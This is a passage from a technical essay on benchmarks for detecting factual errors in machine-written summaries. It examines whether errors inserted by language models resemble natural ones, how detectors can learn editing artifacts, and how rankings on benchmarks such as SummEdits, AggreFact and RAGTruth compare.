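Even domain sizes don't make the examples independent, because the 635 or so summaries in an average domain come from only about 23 documents.

Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent examples by dividing the number of examples by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of examples per document and *ρ* is the correlation between results for examples from the same document. With 28 edits per document and an assumed correlation of 0.1, 635 examples carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. For a detector with an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error then grows from about three points to about six. A gap of four or five points between two domains could easily come from the choice of documents.

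Low scores from several detectors on the same domain add little evidence that the domain is hard, because the detectors were all tested on the same documents. GPT-4's score on bills is nine points below its next-lowest domain score, so that gap is less likely to be due to chance, but it still comes from only about 30 bills.

Margins of error can account for this. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem with sentences from the same summary. To estimate the uncertainty in their models' error rates, they drew whole summaries at random 2,000 times and recalculated the rates each time. For SummEdits, one would instead draw whole documents with all their edits. Adding new documents would reduce the uncertainty much more than adding edits of the same documents, which would help only a little.

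Covering ten domains doesn't make the errors realistic either. ChatGPT wrote the edits in all ten, so any pattern in how it inserts errors can appear in every domain. Summarisers, however, may make different kinds of error in bills than in chats.

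## Can a detector recognise the editing instead of the error?

A model that inserts an error into a summary may also change other wording. Suppose it turns "£90,000 a year" in the Eastmere summary into "£19,000 annually". Only the wrong figure makes the summary inconsistent with the article. But if the model often replaces "a year" with "annually", and it has edited only the inconsistent summaries, a detector can learn to flag "annually" without looking at the article.

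Suppose a benchmark contains 100 consistent, journalist-written summaries of council budget stories and an inconsistent edited copy of each. "Annually" appears in 5 of the originals and 60 of the copies. A program that flags every summary containing that word accepts 95% of the consistent summaries and catches 60% of the inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. On a summariser's own output, where the word has nothing to do with errors, the same program would do no better than guessing.

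The shortcut disappears if the model also makes harmless edits to the journalists' summaries and the builder uses the edited summaries as the consistent examples. If "annually" also appears in 60 of these, the program accepts only 40% of the consistent summaries, and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%.

### Leaving out the document

To check for such shortcuts, a benchmark builder can train a classifier on the labelled summaries without their source documents and see whether it predicts the labels better than chance. The builder doesn't have to guess which words reveal the label.

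This *summary-only baseline* comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). In some large collections, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that their writing habits revealed many of the labels. A simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in a hypothesis did far better than always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied a similar test to ten collections and urged researchers to report it for new ones.

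Utama and colleagues ran the test on Falsesum, FactCC's rule-edited data and DocNLI, a collection made partly by using a language model to replace words and sentences in news summaries. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of classifiers that were never given a document.

| Classifier | FactCC | DocNLI | Falsesum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner label | 50.8 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| Word vectors, ignoring word order | 60.4 | 70.4 | 56.1 |
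| BiLSTM, a small network that reads words in order | 68.3 | 73.0 | 57.6 |
| RoBERTa | 82.2 | 78.5 | 69.4 |

The FactCC result is surprising because its program paraphrased sentences and added noise in both classes. The error rules probably revealed the labels by producing phrases such as "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Falsesum's trained generator produced more natural errors, but RoBERTa still scored 19 points above chance on them.

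These scores reflect implausible claims as well as traces of editing. A classifier with some knowledge of football can reject the claim that Luis Suarez "took three minutes to ignite symbolism" without seeing the article, and it could reject the same nonsense from a summariser. The baseline can't separate this implausibility from an editor's habits of wording.

A high score also doesn't prove that a detector with access to the document ignores it, as the title of *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) points out. A score at chance doesn't prove that a benchmark has no shortcuts, either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrated this with an extreme case, using three copies of every hypothesis, each with a different label, and replacing the premise with the label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis has to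 guess, but one that sees both texts can read the answer in the premise.

In summaries, word overlap is a more realistic example, because a detector can catch many extrinsic errors just by checking whether the summary's words appear in the article. Utama and colleagues found a related weakness in a detector trained on FactCC's data. On real model summaries that copied most of their wording from the article, it accepted too many of the inconsistent ones and scored close to 50%.

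### One editor for both classes, or different ones

SummEdits avoids the simplest form of the shortcut because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote both the consistent and the inconsistent versions. But the edits that keep a summary consistent still look different from those that make it inconsistent. In a consistent version of the TikTok summary, staff are "instructed" to "remove" the app from work devices and "get rid of it" on personal ones. The inconsistent version inserts "not required". A classifier could learn that awkward synonyms suggest a consistent summary and that "not" suggests an inconsistent one.

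The second cue can't help a detector much by itself. Laban and colleagues found inserted negations in 18% of the inconsistent summaries. A program that flagged all of these and nothing else would have a balanced accuracy of (100% + 18%) / 2 = 59%. A program that flagged every summary containing a negation would score lower, because some consistent summaries also contain them.

*SummExecEdit* is more exposed to this problem because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote its inconsistent half, while its consistent half comes from older edits by GPT-3.5-turbo. The newer models replaced a single passage in each summary and were told not to use negations, antonyms or random changes of name, date or number, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo could change several words throughout a summary. Scattered synonyms may therefore suggest that a summary is consistent, and a single smoothly worded new detail may suggest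 that it is inconsistent.

Nobody appears to have measured how well this shortcut works, and neither benchmark's paper reports a summary-only baseline. The test would be easy to run because both datasets are public, but all the edits of a document would have to go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier could memorise the seed. If most of the Eastmere summaries in its training data give the saving as £90,000, it can flag one that gives £19,000 without seeing the article.

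Recognising the editing instead of the error is unlikely to have raised the published *SummExecEdit* scores much. The language models had no training on the benchmark, so they could not learn from it which style went with which label, and the best of them was right only about 74% of the time. This shortcut would be a more serious problem for a detector trained on part of the benchmark and tested on the rest.

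### Rewriting true articles

In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a detector's score came from recognising a model's style. In their benchmark, all the true articles are news articles written by people in English, Russian and Kazakh, and all the false ones are versions that language models rewrote to include false or misleading content. They trained two detectors, based on the language models ReMBERT and mDeBERTa, to tell the true articles from the false ones. The detectors received only the article to classify, with no source to check it against.

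The team then had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which had written the false Russian articles, rewrite 290 true ones without adding anything false. They also collected 290 false, human-written stories that a fact-checking organisation had debunked, some of them translated from Kazakh. The table shows the share of each group that the detectors flagged as false.

| Russian text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
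| True, written by people | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| True, rewritten by Gemini | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, written by Gemini | 98.6% | 89.3% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96.2% |

When the true articles are by people and the false ones by Gemini, as in the benchmark, the two detectors have similar balanced accuracies of 82% and 84%. When Gemini writes both, ReMBERT's balanced accuracy falls to 49%, which is no better than chance, and mDeBERTa's falls to 65%.

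The result depends on Gemini having kept the facts unchanged. Some rewrites may have introduced errors, but probably not all 290 did. The detectors also flagged nearly all the false stories written by people (last row of the table), so they respond to something besides machine style. That may not be falsehood either. The true articles came from established news outlets and the false stories didn't, so the two groups probably differ in style too.

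These detectors could use only the text itself. A summary detector can also compare the summary with its source document, so it has less need to rely on style, though it could still learn to do so if trained on a badly built benchmark.

### The PARALLAX results

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that flaws in the benchmarks explain much of the reported progress in detecting false output. Their evidence comes mostly from question answering, and most of their 22 detectors use a language model's internal states (the numbers it computes as it processes a text), which few summary detectors do.

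To look for shortcuts, they used a baseline that compares only words:

*s* = cos(tfidf(*r*<sub>hal</sub>), tfidf(*r*<sub>ref</sub>))

Here *r*<sub>hal</sub> is the false answer and *r*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference answer. TF-IDF turns each text into a list of word counts weighted towards rarer words, and the cosine measures how similar the two lists are. The baseline reached a ROC AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, for which ChatGPT wrote the false examples (*HaluEval*, 2023).

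The baseline that scored 0.98 uses the reference answer, which a detector in normal use doesn't have. The formula covers only false answers, but if the baseline scores correct answers in the same way, it compares each one with itself and gives it a perfect 1. Almost any false answer will then score lower, however natural its wording. The 0.98 therefore shows that false answers differ from the correct ones, not that someone could identify them by their style. It is still relevant to the study's detectors, because the prompt contained the correct answer in four of the six datasets.

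For the other two datasets, the paper's results table gives a baseline score of 0.77 on HaluBench and no score on RAGTruth. A diagram in the paper shows the baseline at about 0.5, or chance, on both. The diagram is probably wrong about HaluBench, because the paper's comparisons with other methods also imply 0.77.

Only about 6% of HaluBench is natural model output, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe it as a set of freely generated answers. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *Lynx*, took 500 correct answers from each of four question-answering datasets and had GPT-4o subtly change another 500 from each to make them wrong. They then added 10,000 examples from HaluEval and 900 natural model outputs from RAGTruth. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) likewise lists HaluBench among the benchmarks whose false answers a language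 model was instructed to write.

This makes the study's most positive result harder to interpret. DRIFT and SAPLMA, two detectors trained on internal states, had a ROC AUC of 0.91 on HaluBench but only 0.47 and 0.46 on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu take the HaluBench scores as a sign of real detection ability, but the detectors may have partly learned to recognise answers written by ChatGPT or GPT-4o. DRIFT scored 0.73 on HaluBench when trained on HaluEval, but this is weak evidence that it generalises, because about two thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval.

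A more useful test replaced HaluEval's prepared answers with answers a model generated freely, and DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Using the new answers removed the giveaway in the prompt, but it also replaced inserted errors with natural ones, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

### Does a model find its own edits easier?

Laban and colleagues worried that SummEdits might favour models similar to GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote its edits. The scores they report show no clear sign of this. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 2.0 points higher than PaLM 2 on FactCC, where rules rather than a language model generated the errors, and 2.3 points higher on SummEdits. Its lead over text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, shrank from 2.0 points on FactCC to 0.6 on SummEdits.

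The models that made the edits had no obvious advantage on *SummExecEdit* either. GPT-4 Turbo judged about 72.9% of the summaries correctly and Claude 3 Opus about 71.0%, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o and 72.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which made none of the edits.

Overall scores could still hide a difference between how well a model detects its own errors and how well it detects another model's. Claude 3 Opus caught 67% of the inconsistent summaries. If each editor wrote half of them, Opus could have caught 60% of its own errors and 74% of GPT-4 Turbo's, or the reverse. A model may miss more of its own errors because it rates them as plausible, or catch more because it recognises them more easily. The published results don't separate the two editors' work, so we can't tell whether either happened.

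There is better evidence that *training* on one editor's work matters. Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx, a detector based on Llama 3 70B, on 2,400 answers, up to half of which GPT-4o had edited in the same way as those in HaluBench. Lynx's accuracy was 8 to 17 points higher than the original model's on the four sets of GPT-4o edits. On RAGTruth, Lynx was 80.2% accurate and the original model 83.8%, although Lynx's training data included some RAGTruth examples. Accepting every answer in that part of the benchmark would have been 82.2% accurate.

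Lynx may have learned to find subtle errors or to recognise GPT-4o's edits. The drop on RAGTruth is a reason to suspect the second, but RAGTruth's different kinds of error and longer answers could also explain it. Adding 2,000 more RAGTruth examples to the training data raised the RAGTruth score to 85.8%.

### Checks for a new benchmark

The summary-only baseline is the easiest check to run, and a builder can learn more from it by also testing the trained classifier on natural errors. If the classifier scores well on the benchmark but at chance on real summaries, it has probably learned patterns left by the editing. If it does well on both, it may be detecting claims that are implausible even without the source.

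Editing the consistent examples too removes many of these cues, provided that the same model edits both classes in the same way and changes about as many words in each. For *SummExecEdit*, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would also need to replace single passages without introducing errors, and a person would need to confirm that the edited summaries are still consistent.

Using several models as editors makes the benchmark less dependent on one model's tendencies, but each editor should write the same share of the consistent summaries as of the inconsistent ones. If Claude writes 50% of the inconsistent summaries and none of the consistent ones, a detector can label Claude's summaries correctly by recognising its writing instead of finding the errors.

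A builder who uses several models to insert errors can also train a detector on one model's edits and test it on another's. If Lynx had been trained on GPT-4o's edits and tested on Claude's, a large gain would have been much harder to attribute to GPT-4o's style. The models should come from different companies, since related models may make similar edits.

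## Do inserted errors resemble the errors that models make?

An edited summary may show no trace of the editing and still contain a kind of error that summarisers rarely make. The low probability of BUMP's edited summaries doesn't show whether their errors are of this kind. A more direct test is to sort inserted and natural errors into the same categories and compare how common each category is in the two groups.

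### The comparison of 2021

Goyal and Durrett made this comparison by hand in 2021, with summarisers that are now several generations old. For XSum, they labelled 100 summaries by BART, then one of the best models. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, they labelled 50 summaries by ten models, from the set Kryściński and colleagues had collected to test FactCC. They also labelled errors inserted in two ways, by applying FactCC's rules and by taking a paraphraser's tenth-best version of a reference summary.

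They used four categories:

- *Entity* errors concern names, dates and quantities, such as "1 July" for the Eastmere closure.
- *Event* errors concern who did what, such as "Ana Ruiz has voted to close the library".
- *Noun-phrase* errors concern other descriptions, such as "the historic library" when the article doesn't mention its age.
- *Other* errors include garbled or repeated text.

Errors in the first three categories can be intrinsic or extrinsic. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic. XSum's references contain unsupported facts, so a model trained on them learns to add unsupported facts too. Most of the intrinsic errors came from wrongly combining information from different parts of an article.

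On CNN and Daily Mail, only 14% of the summaries had errors, and most of the errors were intrinsic errors about events. They typically arose when a model shortened or merged sentences. In one summary, two boys from Delaware were "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were actually in hospital after a trip there.

Neither kind of inserted error matched these patterns. FactCC's rules produced intrinsic event errors almost entirely by swapping pronouns, and none of the rules merges two sentences and omits a detail between them, such as the hospital.

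The samples were small, and the labels involved some judgement. On 50 summaries that both researchers labelled, they agreed 74% of the time on which words were wrong. When they had marked the same words, they agreed on the category 84% of the time. This suggests that they agreed on both about 62% of the time. Small differences between two sets of errors therefore mean little, but this disagreement can't explain why the rules almost never produce a common type of error.

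### Training on inserted errors

Goyal and Durrett also trained detectors on each kind of inserted error and tested them both on new examples of the same kind and on real model summaries. The table shows the balanced accuracy (%) of DAE, their arc-based detector.

| Training errors | Articles | New inserted errors | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | CNN/Daily Mail | 95.4 | 76.7 |
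| Low-ranked paraphrases | CNN/Daily Mail | 97.3 | 72.1 |
| FactCC's rules | XSum | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | XSum | 97.1 | 53.0 |

The two other detectors gave similar results. All scored between 91% and 98% on new inserted errors, but none exceeded 76.7% on real CNN and Daily Mail summaries or 54.2% on XSum. The paraphraser's errors were no better for training than rule-made ones, although they come from a language model and might be expected to be more realistic.

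During training, the detector's scores also rose steadily on new inserted errors but went up and down on real CNN and Daily Mail summaries. A developer who watched only the score on inserted errors would not know when the detector worked best on real summaries.

The difference in errors probably matters less than the XSum result suggests. The consistent training examples came from XSum's references, about three quarters of which contain unsupported material. A detector trained on them learns to accept the kind of addition that BART often makes, so it could fail on BART's summaries even if the inserted errors were realistic. CNN and Daily Mail references are more reliable, so the drop there, from about 95% to 77%, is better evidence that inserted errors differ from models' errors. But FactCC's rules edit article sentences, not summaries, so some of that drop may come from the change from article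 sentences to summaries.

Next, the researchers trained DAE on 2,000 XSum summaries in which annotators for Maynez and colleagues had marked the unsupported words. It reached 78.7% on 500 other summaries from the same collection. When the training data had only a verdict on each summary, without the marked words, DAE reached 70.9%. With inserted errors, the location of the wrong words is known without annotation.

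However, the best detector trained on the XSum labels scored 55.9% on CNN and Daily Mail, compared with 76.7% for DAE trained on rule-generated errors. Real errors from XSum were therefore worse training data for CNN and Daily Mail than artificial errors were. Within XSum, by contrast, including summaries by the model under test in the training data changed the score by at most three points for each of the four summarisers.

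Differences in how often errors occur may partly explain why detectors trained on one collection fail on another. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) shows that trained detectors tend to flag errors at the rate found in their training data. A detector trained on RAGTruth's summaries, which mostly contain little unsupported text, flagged too little. One trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain errors, flagged too much on question-answering data with few errors. Similarly, the detector trained on XSum, where most summaries contained errors, may have rejected too many of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, few of which did.

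A study from outside summarisation gives a more favourable result for inserted errors. *HalluPeer* (2026) used a language model to insert errors into peer reviews of scientific papers, then trained detectors on the results. It tested them on 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which annotators had found 20 genuine errors. A detector based on Qwen3-32B found all 20 but had a false-positive rate of 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms if each error was in a different review. Training on inserted errors can therefore help a detector find real ones, although the test included only 20 real errors, and they were made by reviewers rather than a summariser.

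### Errors made by newer models

BART and the older summarisers learned from pairs of articles and reference summaries. Chat models can summarise from a prompt alone, so they should be less likely to copy the faults of one set of reference summaries. Three collections record the errors that chat models made in 2023 and 2024.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) is a collection of almost 18,000 texts by six models, including summaries of 943 news articles, in which annotators marked errors. It separates *conflict*, which contradicts the source, from *baseless information*, which adds to it, and grades both as evident or subtle. In one evident conflict, the article said that about 500 injured people went to Kathmandu for treatment, most of them by road, but the model wrote that a team had airlifted all 500. In a subtle one, the model changed a law against "disparaging" trademarks into a law against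 "disqualified" ones.

Across the three tasks in the collection, baseless information was much more common than information that conflicted with the source. The number of errors varied widely between models. GPT-3.5-turbo made errors in 54 of its 943 news summaries (5.7%), GPT-4 in 74 (7.8%) and Mistral 7B in 617 (65.4%). Errors were also more common towards the end of a summary, a pattern that an editor inserting errors may not reproduce.

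Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, studied 1,479 summaries of broadcast interviews and city council meetings by five models. Professional linguists judged every sentence, and the team sorted the errors into seven types:

- *Extrinsic information*: the summary adds something that the source doesn't contain.
- *Mis-referencing*: it attaches a real property or event to the wrong thing, such as calling a current fleet over budget when its replacement is.
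- *Opinion stated as fact*: it reports one speaker's view that airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves as if it were established.
- *Reasoning error*: it turns planned cuts of 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs into a total of 300,000.
- *Tense or modality error*: it says that a judge "has allowed" students to graduate when the ruling only could allow it.
- *Contradiction*: it says the opposite of the source.
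- *Nuanced meaning shift*: it says that a trial will begin on Monday when the trial will resume.

Each summary had to focus on a given topic. When the conversation barely mentioned that topic, most models added more unsupported information. These summaries are closer to what Belikova and Rykov call semi-natural data, because the request made errors more likely.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers the most recent summarisers, with 660 summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators could label an unsupported passage *unwanted*, *benign* or *questionable*. Changing "The Earth was believed flat" to "The Earth was flat" is unwanted. Saying that a university with students from 90 nations has a diverse student body is benign, because the reader can reasonably infer it.

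Some of the source passages were designed to induce errors. One mentions a song called "Hourglass" by the duo Disclosure and an album of the same name by James Taylor, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album. This error resembles the merged sentences that Goyal and Durrett found, but the people who built the passage had put the song and the album together to invite it.

FaithBench can't show how often each kind of error occurs in normal use, because Bao and colleagues chose articles whose summaries detectors disagreed about. This mostly excludes errors that every detector catches and errors that every detector misses. In this selection, 39.3% of GPT-4o's summaries had unwanted errors, but the figure for ordinary articles could be much lower.

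### Categories that don't line up

SummEdits sorts its edits into entity changes, antonyms, invented facts and negations. The next table applies three sets of categories to errors in a summary of the Eastmere article. Some of the choices of category are debatable.

| Error | TofuEval | RAGTruth | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "because visitor numbers have fallen" | extrinsic information | evident baseless information | invented fact |
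| "has not voted to close the library" | contradiction | evident conflict | negation |
| "Ana Ruiz has voted to close the library" | mis-referencing | evident conflict | entity change |
| "The motion passed by nine votes" | reasoning error | evident conflict | invented fact or entity change |
| "has voted to scale back the library" | nuanced meaning shift | subtle conflict | entity change |
| "The closure will certainly save £90,000 a year" | tense or modality error | subtle conflict | no clear match |
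| "The nearest other library is too far away", if Ruiz had only given this as her view | opinion stated as fact | subtle conflict | no clear match |

SummEdits' categories describe how the editor changed the words, while the other two mostly describe how the result differs from the source. An entity change can contradict the source or add something new. The category isn't limited to names and numbers, so it can include several of TofuEval's subtler types.

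An editor could present an opinion as fact by deleting "Ruiz said", but none of the four categories describes a deletion. Belikova and Rykov compare many such sets of categories and conclude that a category in one set often overlaps with several in another.

The schemes also differ in what they count as an error. In FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks fourth of ten models if only unwanted errors count, with errors in 49.2% of its summaries. If benign and questionable errors count too, that share rises to 83.6% and the model falls to joint seventh. A SummEdits annotator might have labeled some of the benign additions consistent and others inconsistent or borderline.

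Error counts can differ even when the categories are similar. For AggreFact, Tang, Goyal and colleagues converted the labels from four collections to one scheme. Two of the collections covered the same XSum summaries but had very different mixes of errors, partly because FRANK's categories were hard to convert. Goyal and Durrett labelled more of BART's XSum errors as intrinsic, while another team labelled more of them as extrinsic errors in noun phrases.

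In the merged data, about half of the errors in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles were extrinsic, whereas Goyal and Durrett had found mostly intrinsic ones in their small sample. A difference between inserted and natural errors is therefore convincing only if it is larger than the difference between two teams labelling the same summaries.

### Why the mix matters

Suppose a detector catches 90% of negations and 60% of meaning shifts. If a benchmark's errors are 80% negations and 20% meaning shifts, the detector catches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of them. If a summariser makes the same two types of error in the opposite proportions, the detector catches only 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%, even though its rate for each type is unchanged.

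TofuEval contains a real difference of this kind. In summaries of interviews, GPT-4 caught about 66% of the inconsistent sentences when the topic was marginal but only 31% when it was a main topic. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues suggest that this is because summaries of marginal topics contain more extrinsic information, which is relatively easy to detect. The sentences differ in other ways too, so this may not explain the whole gap.

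If a benchmark reports a score for each type, a user can correct for the mix by *reweighting*. Write *r*ₜ for the share of errors of type *t* that the detector catches in the benchmark, and *w*ₜ for that type's share of the errors a summariser makes. The expected share caught in use is then:

*R* = Σₜ *w*ₜ*r*ₜ

Finding *w*ₜ requires labelling a sample of the summariser's own errors. The formula also assumes that the detector catches the same share of each error type in use as in the benchmark. If it catches 60% of inserted meaning shifts but only 30% of natural ones, it will catch 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42% of the errors in the example's second mix, not the 66% that reweighting predicts.

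This assumption can fail even between two sets of natural errors. Tang, Goyal and colleagues report the share of each error type that several detectors caught on CNN and Daily Mail and on XSum. The table shows the overall share caught in each set, calculated from their figures, and the share predicted for XSum by reweighting the CNN and Daily Mail results to XSum's mix of error types. It leaves out errors that affect a whole sentence, because the CNN and Daily Mail results have no such category.

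| Detector | Caught on CNN/Daily Mail (%) | Predicted for XSum (%) | Caught on XSum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 73.8 | 75.3 | 49.8 |
| QAFactEval | 65.9 | 67.9 | 63.0 |
| ChatGPT | 56.9 | 57.5 | 79.3 |

Reweighting predicted that SummaC would catch the most XSum errors and ChatGPT the fewest, but ChatGPT caught the most and SummaC the fewest. The prediction for QAFactEval was close only because overestimates for some error types partly offset underestimates for others. The share of errors QAFactEval caught fell from 79.1% on CNN and Daily Mail to 55.1% on XSum for extrinsic noun-phrase errors, and rose from 51.7% to 75.2% for intrinsic predicate errors.

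Some of these changes may reflect how strict the detectors were, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each set of articles. ChatGPT answered yes or no and had no threshold, so thresholds can't explain its change. But it may have rejected XSum summaries more readily in general, which would raise both the share of errors it caught and the number of false alarms.

Finer categories can reduce the problem, for instance by splitting "wrong number" into "number copied incorrectly" and "number calculated incorrectly". But each new category needs enough examples for a reliable score, and annotators may disagree more often about which category an error belongs to. Reweighting is therefore most useful when inserted and natural errors of the same type are about equally hard to find, which someone has to check on real summaries.

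### Natural errors change too

One possible defence of inserted errors is that natural errors also become unrepresentative as summarisers change. Tang, Goyal and colleagues tested this by grouping AggreFact's summaries by the age of the model that wrote them. The oldest group includes pointer-generator networks, which can copy words from the article, and the newest includes BART, PEGASUS and T5. The table gives balanced accuracy, in per cent, on CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

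| Detector | Oldest summarisers | Newest summarisers |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 |
| SummaC | 76.3 | 63.3 |
| ChatGPT | 74.3 | 66.2 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 |
| Average of all nine detectors | 72.6 | 59.8 |

The older models made more obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves. They also wrote about 70% of the CNN and Daily Mail test summaries, so a detector's overall score mostly measured how well it caught errors that newer models no longer made. Results on XSum were mixed, and some detectors did better on the newest summarisers, so newer errors are not always harder to find.

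The kinds of error can also change from older models to newer ones. In FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues found that BART and another pretrained model made fewer errors about events, names and circumstances than older summarisers did. A larger share of their errors were in the links between sentences, such as a pronoun with no clear referent or events in the wrong order. XSum's one-sentence summaries can't contain errors of this kind, and SummEdits has no separate category for them.

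Detectors change as well, so a benchmark built from difficult examples can soon become easier. On FaithBench, GPT-4o scored 56.3% with a simple prompt in 2024. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), it scored 79.5% with a different prompting method, FaithJudge, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached 84.0%.

The reply gives a good reason not to judge today's summarisers by an old set of natural errors. But it doesn't show that inserted errors are realistic, because a newer editor may write subtler errors without making the same ones as a newer summariser. Researchers need fresh samples of natural errors to find out, and these take a long time to collect when errors are rare. At GPT-4's error rate in RAGTruth, annotators would have to read about 1,270 news summaries to find 100 with an error. That would take more than 600 hours at FRANK's pace of 30 minutes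 per summary.

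## Does a score on inserted errors predict performance on real ones?

People make three claims about benchmarks of inserted errors. The weakest is that a detector that does badly on inserted errors is a bad detector. A stronger claim is that these benchmarks rank detectors in the right order. The strongest is that a detector will be about as accurate in use as it was on the benchmark.

### Exposing bad detectors

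Gabriel and colleagues inserted one, two and then three errors into reference summaries and recorded how ten automatic scores changed. They also labelled the errors in 500 summaries generated by T5, a language model fine-tuned for summarising, and checked whether summaries with more errors got lower scores.

The table gives some of the results for XSum. Its inserted errors include negated verbs and swapped pronouns, but none involve names. ROUGE measures overlap in wording, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare words by meaning. SummaQA uses questions based on the article, while FEQA uses questions based on the summary.

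| Score | No inserted errors | Three inserted errors | Correlation with errors in T5's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.92 | +0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 9.32 | 9.55 | +0.07 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.72 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.26 | −0.17 |
| SummaQA-F1 | 4.48 | 4.14 | −0.12 |
| FEQA | 27.87 | 26.06 | +0.04 |

A score that works should fall as errors are inserted and correlate negatively with real errors. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fail both tests. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that inserting errors is an effective way to find weak scores. FEQA is an exception because it fell when they inserted errors, and fell much further (to 15.81) when the errors were in names, but had no clear relation to the real errors in T5's summaries.

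The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly any of the scores worked on T5's summaries. When nearly every score is bad, a test that rejects some of them will usually be right about those. Only two of the team's 20 correlations, ten for XSum and ten for a set of chat summaries, were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. With 250 XSum summaries, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true value behind +0.07 could easily be zero.

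ROUGE-1 gives a summary a higher score after someone adds three errors to it, so it can't be a good measure of consistency, whatever its correlations are. But a detector that misses checked, inserted errors may still do well in use if summarisers rarely make errors of that kind. DAE, for example, scored only 55.7% on SummEdits but came first of 13 detectors on AggreFact, where the errors are natural.

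### Ranking detectors

Laban and colleagues ran the same 13 detectors on AggreFact and SummEdits. They didn't calculate how well the two rankings agree, but their published scores are enough to calculate this. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy in per cent, with its rank in brackets, and the squared difference between the two ranks.

| Detector | AggreFact | SummEdits | Squared difference |
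|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 76.0 (1) | 55.7 (11) | 100 |
| QAFactEval | 73.9 (2) | 65.7 (5) | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 73.6 (3) | 82.4 (1) | 4 |
| SummaC | 71.6 (4) | 58.8 (9) | 25 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.2 (5) | 71.3 (2) | 9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 64.8 (6) | 70.7 (3) | 9 |
| Cohere Command XL | 63.1 (7) | 55.1 (12) | 25 |
| Bard | 62.7 (8) | 63.7 (6) | 4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 60.3 (9) | 56.1 (10) | 1 |
| PaLM 2 | 57.0 (10) | 69.0 (4) | 36 |
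| text-davinci-002 | 54.3 (11) | 60.1 (7) | 16 |
| text-davinci-001 | 53.3 (12) | 51.9 (13) | 1 |
| Claude 1.3 | 50.6 (13) | 59.8 (8) | 25 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* detectors whose ranks differ by *d*:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 264) / (13 × 168) ≈ 0.27

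This correlation is weak. The difference in subject matter explains little of the weakness, because AggreFact contains only news, and using only the news part of SummEdits raises the correlation just to 0.34. Among the ten language models alone, the correlation is 0.68, and the top three are the same on both benchmarks. Much of the disagreement comes from DAE, and the correlation for the other 12 detectors is 0.50.

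Thirteen detectors are also too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.27 runs from about −0.3 to 0.7. Laban and colleagues also dropped any model that scored 60% or less on FactCC's rule-made errors. Including these weak models would probably have raised the correlation, since very weak models tend to rank last on every test.

A correlation of 0.27 would count more heavily against inserted errors if natural benchmarks agreed closely with each other. The same 13 detectors also have scores on DialSummEval, the set of model-written dialogue summaries, and on the FactCC examples. These are the rank correlations:

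| | AggreFact (natural) | DialSummEval (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| SummEdits | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| FactCC's rule-made errors | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| DialSummEval | 0.57 | |

Although its errors are inserted, SummEdits agrees with DialSummEval slightly better than AggreFact does. Scores on the crude FactCC errors agree with both benchmarks of natural errors better than SummEdits scores do. With so few detectors, these differences could be due to chance, but the table shows no sign that subtler inserted errors produce a more accurate ranking.

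AggreFact's wrong labels also affect its ranking. GPT-4 finished only 2.4 points behind DAE, and most of GPT-4's apparent false alarms were real errors that the annotators had missed. With correct labels, GPT-4 might well have ranked first, as it did on SummEdits.

### The effect of thresholds

The specialised detectors had another advantage on AggreFact because Laban and colleagues tuned thresholds for them, whereas the language models only answered a prompt. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports results for six of the same detectors on AggreFact's two news collections, but without tuning thresholds for each dataset. The last column below averages the two collections.

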